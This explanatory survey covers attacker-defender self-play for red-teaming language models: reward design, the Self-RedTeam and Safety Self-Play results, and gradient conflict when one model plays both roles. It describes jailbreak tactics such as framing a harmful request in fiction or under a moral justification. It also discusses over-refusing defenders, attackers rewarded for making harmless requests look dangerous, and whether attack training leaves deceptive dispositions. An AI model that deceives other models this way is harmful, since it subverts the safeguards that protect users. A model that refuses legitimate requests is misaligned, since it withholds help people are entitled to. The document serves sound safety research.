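# Attacker-defender self-play for red-teaming language models and its effects on model dispositions

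## Training models to attack other models, and what counts as a lasting tendency

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Developers red-team large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, to learn when the models help with requests they should refuse or follow instructions that a third party has inserted into their input. People did most of this work at first, but since 2022 developers have also used other language models for it. They reward one model, the attacker, for making another fail, and often reward the other, the defender, for resisting attacks while staying useful. Training the attacker and defender against each other's current versions is called self-play, though in the strict sense self-play means that a single model plays both sides.

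Attacker-defender self-play is meant to make the defender more robust, but it also gives a model extensive practice at tricking another model. In some schemes, the same model plays both roles. Whether the model keeps any hostile or manipulative tendencies after self-play ends is a separate question from how well it attacks, and researchers have measured attacking ability far more thoroughly.

Two kinds of attack recur, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions it should not trust, such as a sentence in a web page that an agent reads while doing a task for its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection,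 in which an outsider works against the user.

### Why developers train attackers

Human testers are effective but expensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that a typical campaign needs dozens to hundreds of annotators to write prompts and answers over many iterations. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that the work can cause annotators psychological trauma. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic and found that those trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they got larger, so finding each failure by hand presumably costs more in a bigger model.

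People also overlook some kinds of abuse. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that sent racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers after hostile users provoked it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for the kind those users tried.

Testing with a fixed list of known attacks takes much less effort, since anyone can rerun the list on the next model, but a defence can do well on the list and badly everywhere else. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the 12 then failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, which work by marking or repeating the text that the model should trust, had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made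 attacks, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence beat both in over 95% of cases. The benchmarks differ between defences, so these figures do not rank them. Training on a fixed list has the same weakness. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue from their work at OpenAI that the sets are small and a model soon overfits to the attack patterns in them.

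A trained attacker is meant to adapt like a human tester while taking as little effort to use as a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers tend either to repeat strategies that already work or to produce new ones that fail. Much of the early work on trained attackers tried to overcome this problem.

Success rates in this field are not always comparable, because researchers count failures differently. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a failure of the defender if at least one attack on it works, while others score every attack separately. If an attack works one time in ten, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed about 65% of the time, so the same defender could have a failure rate of 65% under the first rule and 10% under the second.

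### How the training works

Researchers train most of these attackers with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The attacker writes a prompt, x, the defender answers with y, and a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores the pair.

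Reward alone tends to drive a language model towards one winning phrase, or towards gibberish that happens to fool the judge. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the attacker as it stood before training. The attacker then maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β · log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

where R is the reward, π(x) is the probability that the attacker gives to the prompt, π_ref(x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how much drift costs. A prompt that the attacker has come to write 100 times as often as the reference model would loses about 4.6β. Perez and colleagues used such a penalty to stop their attacker from collapsing onto a single question. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point to another benefit, that it keeps the search within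 text a human could read. The penalty applies to what the model writes during training, however, and puts no direct limit on how its behaviour changes elsewhere.

Many schemes treat attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues think this describes safety training poorly because the two sides' goals are not perfect opposites, so they give each side its own reward.

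An adapter is a small set of parameters that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can later remove to restore the original. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), learns a correction to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 correction adds about 524,000 parameters to the original 16.8 million, or roughly 3%.

### From a fixed target to two learners

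Later work builds on an experiment Perez and colleagues ran at DeepMind in 2022. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and their attacker started from the same model. A smaller classifier judged whether each of the chatbot's replies was offensive. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning with the weakest drift penalty they tried, the figure passed 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. Perez and colleagues did not train the chatbot during the experiment, so these questions kept working.

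Ge and colleagues trained the target as well as the attacker, starting both from the same 65-billion-parameter model and about 2,400 hand-written prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had succeeded before, the target answered, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe answers and the target on the answers that were both safe and helpful, without reinforcement learning. After four rounds, the target's rate of violations on adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, while its helpfulness on ordinary prompts held steady.

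In the same year, Ma and colleagues modelled the exchange as a multi-turn dialogue game in which both sides optimise. They argued that earlier attackers were alike because their target was fixed. An attacker whose opponent never changes will overuse whatever works, and in their illustration 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. They addressed this with a population of attackers and a measure that favoured diversity among them.

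In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) went back to training only the attacker and changed its reward. A language model first generated many varied goals, each with its own grading question. The attacker then made several attempts in a row and was rewarded for attacks that succeeded and differed in style from its previous ones.

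From 2025 on, several groups used reinforcement learning to train the attacker and defender at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because, when attacking and patching alternate, each side trains against an opponent that is already out of date.

### Who holds the weights

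These newer schemes differ in where they store what the attacker learns, which matters a good deal for any tendency that might outlast the attacker role.

In the most compact arrangement, one model plays both attacker and defender with the same weights, and only its instructions determine which role it takes. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam and the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) both work this way. Every update that improves the attacker also changes the defender's parameters, and the released model has spent roughly half its training as the attacker.

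A middle option is to freeze one model and train two adapters for it, one for attack and one for defence. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *The Attacker in the Mirror* to fix problems they saw in shared weights. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) later applied it in *Reflections and Fragments* to attacks that spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also uses an adapter for each side and switches which one it trains every ten steps. Because the underlying model never changes, a developer can ship it with the defender's adapter and leave out the attacker's.

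The remaining option is to train two or more separate models. *MAGIC* (2026) describes a scheme that freezes each side while the other learns, Paulus and colleagues update both together, and OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied population of defenders. Training separate models takes more memory and computing power, but the defender only reads attacks and is never rewarded for writing one. If attack training changes a model's dispositions, the change should be in the attacker, which the developer can restrict access to or delete. Reading attacks might still change the defender's dispositions, though by a different mechanism.

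### Skill, habit and disposition

Training may give an attacker model a skill, a habit or a disposition, but a high success rate is evidence only of the skill.

The "invisible" question is a clear example of skill. Perez and colleagues' attacker had learned what makes one particular chatbot misbehave, and a model could have that knowledge but never use it unless someone asked. All the success rates in the history above measure skill in this sense.

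A habit is something the model does whenever it has the attacker's instructions, and not otherwise. For example, a model in the attacker role might routinely invent a respectable purpose for a harmful request. If the same model, without those instructions, states the purpose truthfully when asked to help with a request to a librarian, then its lying, though real, is a habit confined to the attacker role.

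A disposition is a tendency that shows in ordinary use, without the instructions of the role in which it arose. A model that learned to lie as an attacker has a disposition to lie if it also lies in ordinary use, for example by padding a note to a librarian with invented credentials that nobody asked for.

Research on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task, gives some reason to expect both lasting tendencies and habits confined to the attacker role. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains that a model can fit its training data by shifting its overall tendencies, or by learning tendencies tied to a context, such as roleplay instructions. An attacker's standing instructions look very much like such a context. But the study also suggests that a context-bound habit shouldn't be assumed harmless, because the behaviour was still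 broad once triggered and the triggers were hard to predict. They included instructions similar to those used in training, instructions that said the opposite, and some that only shared a few words with them.

There is also a theoretical argument that attack training in particular might produce a disposition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. In a zero-sum game, lowering the opponent's score raises one's own. A general inclination to harm the other party would therefore earn as much reward as the narrower aim of winning the game, and training could produce either. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't consider that language-model attackers are prompted to attack, so obedience earns the same reward as hostility. Macé and colleagues offer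 no experiments, and say that good tests for spite have yet to be developed.

Telling a lasting disposition from role-specific behavior requires evidence from outside the self-play game. A tendency counts as a disposition if it appears without the role's instructions, appears on unrelated tasks, and persists after further training.

Removing the attacker's instructions is the easiest of these tests to run. Because some triggers work even when a prompt only roughly matches them, the test should include prompts that resemble those instructions as well as an empty prompt.

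The test on unrelated tasks is more demanding than a standard safety benchmark, which mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could refuse all of them and still be subtly misleading when it negotiates a refund or reports on its own code.

Further training matters because developers seldom release a model straight after one exercise, and later training may remove what the model learned earlier or only hide it. As *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) recounts, fine-tuning on harmless data can stop emergent misalignment from appearing in the usual evaluations while leaving some that contextual cues can bring back. In its own experiments, on models that had learned the bad behaviour under an instruction asking for it, the strongest cues were those that put the model in an internal state close to the one the instruction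 produced. Attacker models may not behave the same way, but a clean result after further training is stronger evidence that a tendency is gone if the tester has also tried such cues.

Each test needs to compare the attacker with the model it started from. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so they started that attacker from a version with its refusals removed. In some controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues started theirs from a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. If an attacker of this kind is unpleasant to talk to, it may have been that way before it was trained to attack.

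## One model in both roles: the game, the rewards and the results

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, is the best-documented scheme in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They used a single model to save memory and to let it find its own blind spots, which an outside attacker might miss. Four of their five starting models were ordinary chat models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

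### One round of the game

Each round starts from a seed, a short plain request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half of the seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless but often resemble the harmful ones. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones.

The model receives the seed and the attacker's instructions. It has to disguise a harmful seed while keeping its intent, or make a harmless seed look like a jailbreak while keeping it harmless. The model writes out its reasoning and then the new prompt, but the training code passes only the prompt to the defender. The same model, now acting as the defender, reasons in private and replies. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement hidden chain-of-thought. It lets the attacker plan a disguise without revealing the plan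 to the defender.

The attacker's instructions describe a contest and the conditions for winning it, while the defender's describe an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant, with no mention of attacks. The defender role is therefore close to how people would use the finished model.

A judge then labels the exchange, excluding the private reasoning. In the main experiments the judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, which labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

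Half of the seeds pass through the attacker. The rest go to the defender unchanged, so that it also trains on plain requests. Every seed produces a defender reply but only half produce an attack, so attacks make up about a third of the reinforcement learning samples.

### The rewards

The judge's labels determine most of the reward. In simplified notation, the totals are

R_D = H + C + T_D

R_A = −H − C + T_A + S

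where D is the defender and A the attacker, and:

- H is +h if the reply is harmless and −h if it is harmful.
- C is +f if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −f if it does the opposite.
- T is a bonus for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format, or an equal penalty for failing to.
- S is a bonus if the attacker's prompt has the same label as its seed, harmful or harmless, or an equal penalty if the label has changed.

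H and C are each added to one side's total and subtracted from the other's, so they form the zero-sum part of the game. If every reward is worth 1, both sides follow the format, and the attacker has kept the seed's intent, the possible results are as follows.

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | H | C | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
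| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |

For example, the attacker might rewrite the seed about deleting government files into a prompt that WildGuard still labels harmful. If the defender refuses, it gets 3 and the attacker gets 0. If the defender writes the program, it gets −1 and the attacker gets 4. The two totals add up to 3 in every row, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

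For the harmless seed about reading public files, the attacker words the request so that it looks suspicious. If the defender answers, it earns 3 and the attacker gets nothing. If the defender refuses, it earns 1 and the attacker gets 2. The attacker is therefore rewarded for making harmless requests look dangerous enough to be refused, as well as for disguising dangerous requests to get harmful help.

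The attacker's instructions for harmless seeds don't mention that it is rewarded when the defender refuses. They define winning as drawing out a harmful reply, and they count a harmless reply, which a refusal normally is, as a loss. With equal weights, though, a refusal earns the attacker the same reward as a harmful answer. Some of the reward on these seeds therefore goes to behaviour that the instructions don't request, which complicates the earlier point about spite, that a prompted attacker can earn its reward simply by obeying.

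The reward for keeping the seed's intent also encourages the attacker to keep it but doesn't force it to. An attacker that turns a harmless seed into a harmful request and gets the defender to help earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, as much as it would earn for a harmless rewrite that the defender refused.

### One update of the shared weights

In each training step, a frozen copy of the current model first plays a batch of rounds. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, then turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse an output did than the average and determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that output's probability. The drift penalty is small (β = 0.01).

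Liu and colleagues compute the average and spread of rewards separately for each role, which they found particularly important for good performance. To see why it might be, suppose the defender refuses nine of ten harmful prompts and fails on one. Using the totals in the table, the defender averages 2.6 and the attacker 0.4. Against a pooled average of 1.5, nine attacks would look bad and nine replies good, largely because defenders score higher in general. The update would mostly teach the model to write less of whatever it writes as an attacker.

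Subtracting each role's own average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.2 gives the one successful attack an advantage of +3 and each failed attack an advantage of −0.33. The reply that complied with the successful attack gets −3, and each refusal gets +0.33. A single update to the shared weights then makes that attack more likely and the reply to it less likely.

The full method adds supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, to the same updates. The examples are 30,000 answers that the original model gave to ordinary prompts, included to preserve its conversational ability. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one, the 14-billion-parameter model won 36.9% of comparisons before training, 21.0% after self-play alone and 38.1% after self-play with the examples. But the examples also made the model less resistant to disguised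 harmful requests, which succeeded 27.2% of the time without the examples and 37.2% with them.

### The theorem

Liu and colleagues justify co-training with a result about a simpler game. In this version, a single score r(x, y), between −1 and 1, rates the defender's reply y to the prompt x. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The attacker tries to make the average score low and the defender tries to make it high:

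min over π_A, max over π_D, of the average of r(x, y)

where π_A is the attacker's policy for writing prompts and π_D is the defender's policy for answering them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies at which neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Theorem 1 states that if the two policies are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, and so is safe.

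The proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful. Suppose the theorem were false and some prompt drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium would also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker, so the defender could gain by changing its policy. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

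The argument is correct for a defender that gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, however, and *MAGIC* notes that the guarantee then holds only in expectation. Suppose the average score at equilibrium is 0, and the attacker never sends a certain prompt that the defender would answer perfectly half the time (scoring 1) and unsafely the other half (scoring −1). The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt, so the equilibrium survives even though half the replies to it are unsafe. *MAGIC* instead uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out unsafe replies, because refusing would always be better. *MAGIC* acknowledges that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models,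 and only approximates one.

Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. The rewards used in practice differ from the theorem's score. Liu and colleagues treat the format and intent terms as soft versions of limits on which policies each side may use. The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the theorem. A harmful answer to a harmless prompt has H = −1 and C = +1, which cancel when the weights are equal. The answer then scores the same as a refusal, but the proof works only if it scores lower. Making h larger than f removes the problem.

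### The defender that always refuses

In May 2026 La Malfa and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. It scores 0 against any attacker, so the attacker can't lower its score. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns a positive score on average, the defender can't raise its score by answering. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which every reply is safe but useless.

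They also describe the opposite extreme, an oracle that declines every malicious prompt and gives the best possible answer to all others. An attacker facing the oracle does best by sending only malicious prompts, on which the oracle also scores 0. The two defenders would be very different for a user, but the average score is the same in both equilibria, so it can't show which one training has reached.

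The objection depends on what the attacker sends. La Malfa and colleagues assume an attacker that stays close to a reference policy of prompts on which helpfulness earns no reward. They prove that small departures from that policy change the defender's best possible score only slightly. For instance, an attacker that moves 5% of its probability to other prompts can raise that score by at most 0.1. An attacker that regularly sent harmless requests would break the always-refuse equilibrium, because the defender could then score higher by answering them.

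Self-RedTeam's practical reward works this way. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques, one of the scheme's senior authors, explains that the defender also loses when it refuses a harmless prompt. With the numbers above, a defender that always refuses earns 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, or 2 on average if the two are equally common. A defender that judges every prompt correctly always earns 3. The attacker can't remove the harmless prompts from the game, because a quarter of all seeds are harmless requests that go straight to the defender.

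This is a good defence of the algorithm, but the theorem still guarantees only safety. The pressure to be useful comes from the harmless seeds and the C term. The defence also doesn't show how much over-refusal results from training in practice, which varies between models.

### Results against models trained in one role

Liu and colleagues ran the experiments on the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a copy of that Llama model with its refusals removed. They used 26,000 seeds. For comparison, they trained some models only as attackers, against a fixed defender, and others only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts.

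The clearest gains were on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, which were not used in training. The table gives attack success rates, here the percentage of these requests that got a harmful reply. Both kinds of training included the ordinary example answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
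| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 |

Self-play also beat defender-only training for all five models on the disguised requests in a second benchmark, WildGuardTest. Its advantage was less consistent across nine measures of how well the models resisted harmful requests. Self-play did better on most of them for the 3B and 14B Qwen models and the Llama without refusals. For the 7B Qwen and the ordinary Llama, defender-only training led on more measures than self-play did, often by a small margin. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, so one would expect self-play to look best on that benchmark.

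The comparison has another problem. From the description of the data, the defender-only models appear to have trained on the plain seeds, with no attacker to disguise them. If so, self-play's advantage could come simply from training on disguised requests rather than from facing an opponent that adapts. Training a defender on the output of a frozen attacker would distinguish between the two explanations.

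The trained models are much safer than the originals but far from completely safe. Liu and colleagues report safety gains of up to 95%, and Jaques describes the trained models as 95% safer. On plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, for example, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a 95% reduction. On the benchmark's disguised requests, it fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, a 60% reduction.

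Attacks that adapt to the target are even harder to defend against. Liu and colleagues tested the three Qwen models with X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, using ten attack plans for each of 50 harmful goals. Self-play lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 62% for the 3B model, from 88% to 80% for the 7B and from 76% to 66% for the 14B.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the Qwen versions of Self-RedTeam themselves and found smaller gains. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, they measured a fall from 94.9% to 88.5% for the 3B model, 89.7% to 72.6% for the 7B and 84.5% to 66.1% for the 14B. They were comparing Self-RedTeam with their own method. Their figures for the untrained models are also higher than those in the Self-RedTeam paper, so the two groups evidently ran the benchmark differently. Both groups found an improvement, but its size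 seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

WildGuard both supplied the reward and scored several of the benchmarks, so the models might have learned to score well on it without becoming safer, but the evidence is mostly against this. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with Qwen3Guard as the judge but still scored it with WildGuard, its attack success rate on the disguised requests was 44.1%, slightly better than the 48.9% with WildGuard as the training judge. The models also improved on the adaptive attacks, which other judges scored.

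### What the attacker learned

To compare the attackers, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks that each had produced from the same seeds late in training. GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The model trained only as an attacker embedded the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. No tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the self-play model's attacks.

They summarised the spread as an effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. Four tactics used equally often would give 4, and uneven use would give a lower number. Self-play scored 4.6 and attacker-only training 1.9. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a separate measure based on similarity of meaning.

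This fits Ma and colleagues' view that a fixed opponent makes attackers repetitive. But self-play without the hidden reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all the versions tested, so diverse attacks seem to require both a changing defender and hidden reasoning in which to plan.

The tactics also show what kind of writing the shared weights were rewarded for. The three most common were describing a harmful request in milder terms, embedding it in a story, and leaving the harm implied. Another 10.7% of attacks gave the request a moral justification. All four tactics misrepresent the request, so it matters whether the model also writes this way outside the attacker role.

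Liu and colleagues didn't test for that directly, but they did run general benchmarks with the models' default chat format, without the game's instructions. The defender-only models are a useful control because they never played the attacker. On IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, the 14B Qwen model scored 80.4% before training, 74.3% after self-play and 74.6% after defender-only training. On TruthfulQA, where a model has to choose the true answer over popular misconceptions, the scores were 51.8%, 51.2% and 51.5%. On these tests, playing the attacker changed the scores very little beyond the effect of the safety training. Neither test would detect a tendency to mislead someone in an open-ended conversation.

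### Safety Self-Play and the replay of failures

Safety Self-Play, the scheme in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also trains one model in both roles but has a simpler reward. The attacker starts from a harmful goal, and a judge scores the defender's reply from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance. The rewards are

attack reward = (score − 1) / 4

defence reward = (5 − score) / 4

so they always add up to 1. A score of 5 gives the attacker 1 and the defender 0, and a score of 3 gives each of them 0.5.

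The always-refuse objection applies fully to Safety Self-Play. Its 5,000 training goals are all harmful and a refusal earns the highest possible reward, so a defender could get a perfect record by refusing everything. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, a refusal earns the lowest score that a safe reply can have. After training with Safety Self-Play, the models refused between 24% and 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. This was less than with the four other defences tested, but there is no figure for the undefended models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the over-refusal the training caused.

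The scheme's main addition is a memory of failures. If an attack earns less than 0.5, its goal goes into one pool. If a defence earns less than 0.5, the prompt that beat it goes into another. Later training draws on both pools, giving each item i the priority

(1 − r_i) + c · √( ln N / (n_i + 1) )

where r_i is the item's latest reward, n_i is the number of times the model has replayed it, N is the size of the pool and c is √2. The first term favours items on which the model does badly and the second favours items it has seldom revisited. In a pool of 80, roughly the size at which the pools levelled off, an item with a reward of 0 after eight replays has a priority of about 2.0. A new item with a reward of 0.25 has about 3.7, so the model would see the new one first. Once an item's reward reaches 0.5, it leaves the pool.

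Replay appears to help. An attack counted as successful if it drew a reply scoring 3 or more. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the Qwen2.5 7B model's attack success rate ranged from 38.6% to 94.5% with no defence, from 4.3% to 5.8% with self-play but no replay, and from 1.3% to 3.0% with both, so most of the improvement came without replay. These rates are much lower than Self-RedTeam's, but the attacks and the rule for counting successes were different. The evaluation also used the same kind of judge and scoring scale as the training, without the checks against other judges that Liu and colleagues made.

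The model also lost some general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, whereas Self-RedTeam left the same model's score almost unchanged. Self-RedTeam uses ordinary example answers and Safety Self-Play has no equivalent, which might explain part of the difference. However, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores held steady even without those answers.

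Because both roles share one set of weights, the trained model that resists jailbreaks can still write them. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the trained Qwen2.5 7B model wrote attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o 59% of the time and against Claude 3.5 31.5% of the time, though it had not trained against either model.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also tested a version with a separate model for each role. On Qwen2.5 7B, its attack success rates were 4.9% to 7.1%, worse than the single model's on all six kinds of jailbreak. This is evidence against La Malfa and colleagues' view that the roles should be kept apart, at least for this scheme.

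## How shared weights make the roles interfere

When the same weights are used for both attacker and defender, an update that improves the defender also changes the attacker, and could make it stronger or weaker. In May 2026, La Malfa and colleagues worked out what determines which happens, and concluded that the two roles need separate policies.

### The combined update

The gradient of an objective is a list with one number per weight, each giving how fast the objective would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a small step along the gradient. In the simplified game behind Self-RedTeam's theorem, where the defender tries to raise the score r(x, y) and the attacker tries to lower it, the gradients are

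g_D = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

g_A = average of −r(x, y) · ∇ log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes the prompt, π(y | x) is the probability that it gives the reply, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes a text more likely. With shared weights the model takes both steps at once, and so moves along the sum:

g_D + g_A = average of r(x, y) · [ ∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x) ]

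If the reply scores well, the update makes that reply more likely and the prompt that elicited it less likely. An unsafe reply scores −1, which reverses both effects.

Although one role's score is the negative of the other's, their gradients don't cancel, because the attacker's gradient runs only through the prompt it wrote and the defender's only through its reply. If each gradient covered both the prompt and the reply, the two would sum to zero.

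Now suppose that the model takes only the defender's step, with a learning rate of η. To a first approximation, the attacker's objective changes by

η · ⟨g_A, g_D⟩

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a defender gradient of (2, 1). If the attacker's gradient is (1, 2), the inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the defender's step improves the attacker by 0.4. If the attacker's gradient is (−1, −2), the inner product is −4, and the same step makes the attacker worse by 0.4.

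These figures cover only the change in how well the attacker writes. The attacker's score also drops by η times the squared length of g_D, or 0.5 here, because the defender now replies better. Training a defender is meant to cause that drop, so it would also occur with separate models, whereas the inner product is added by sharing weights.

When the model takes both steps together, the aligned gradients add up to (3, 3), and each role gains 0.9 from its own writing, compared with 0.5 if trained alone. The opposed gradients add up to (1, −1), and each role gains only 0.1, four fifths less than if trained alone.

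La Malfa and colleagues expect something like the opposed case. They argue that the model gradually stops using attacks it can already resist but doesn't find better ones, and settles at mediocre performance in both roles, an outcome they call self-consistency.

### What the derivation leaves out

Part of this argument applies to any attacker, since one with separate weights also learns to drop prompts that fail and, in a working game, looks for others. Sharing weights causes extra trouble only if the training step that improves the model's defense also makes it worse at writing attacks, which depends on the inner product.

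The derivation also treats attacker and defender as the same policy. In a footnote, La Malfa and colleagues say they omit the seed and the separate role instructions "without loss of generality". The omission matters a good deal here because a language model can write very differently under different instructions, so two roles with the same weights can still follow two different policies. The formula for the inner product still holds when the instructions are put back, but the mathematics then doesn't determine the inner product's sign or size, so these have to be measured.

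*MAGIC* objected in February 2026 that shared weights inevitably produce conflicting gradients. *Reflections and Fragments*, published by La Malfa and colleagues in October, measured this conflict. They had an untrained Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters play both roles in conversations built on 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. For each conversation, they computed the update each role would have made to the shared weights, then took the cosine between the two. The cosine is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is −1 for opposite gradients, 0 for unrelated ones, and −0.8 in the opposed example above.

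On harmful goals, the cosine between the two roles' gradients averaged about −0.01. It was negative in 66% of conversations, where chance would give 50%, and the average was about three times the size that unrelated gradients would typically produce. The roles therefore did conflict, but only slightly. If the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.01 reduces each role's progress in a step by 1%, compared with 80% for a cosine of −0.8.

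The size of the conflict also depends on the reward. When the reward was a single verdict at the end of each conversation instead of credit for every turn, the cosine was −0.057, nearly six times as large. Self-RedTeam also gives its main reward at the end of an exchange, so the larger figure may be closer to its case. Both figures come from a single point in training, so they don't show how the conflict builds up over hundreds of steps.

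The conflict between the roles is specific to each exchange. When La Malfa and colleagues paired an attacker's gradient with a defender's gradient from a different conversation, the cosine was slightly positive. When they removed the rewards and simply made each role's text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059. The same weights therefore support both kinds of writing to some extent, and the conflict comes from the opposing rewards. A prompt and its reply share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which could explain this overlap without anything like a shared attitude.

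### Refusals in the attacker role

In Self-RedTeam, defender behavior leaked into the attacker role: the model sometimes refused when asked to rewrite a seed as an attack. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 5,000 attacks from each model at three points between steps 100 and 200 of training, and used another language model to count the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.27% of the time, the version of Llama with its refusals removed 7.21%, and the three Qwen models between 0.04% and 0.11%.

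The behaviour varied between training runs. One Llama checkpoint refused both a harmful request and a harmless history question about the Khmer Rouge. Another checkpoint, whose prompts were drawn with the same random seed, rewrote both.

Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much. They think that the effects of strong safety training can carry over to the attacker through the shared weights, and that the problem is specific to Llama rather than a general limit of their method.

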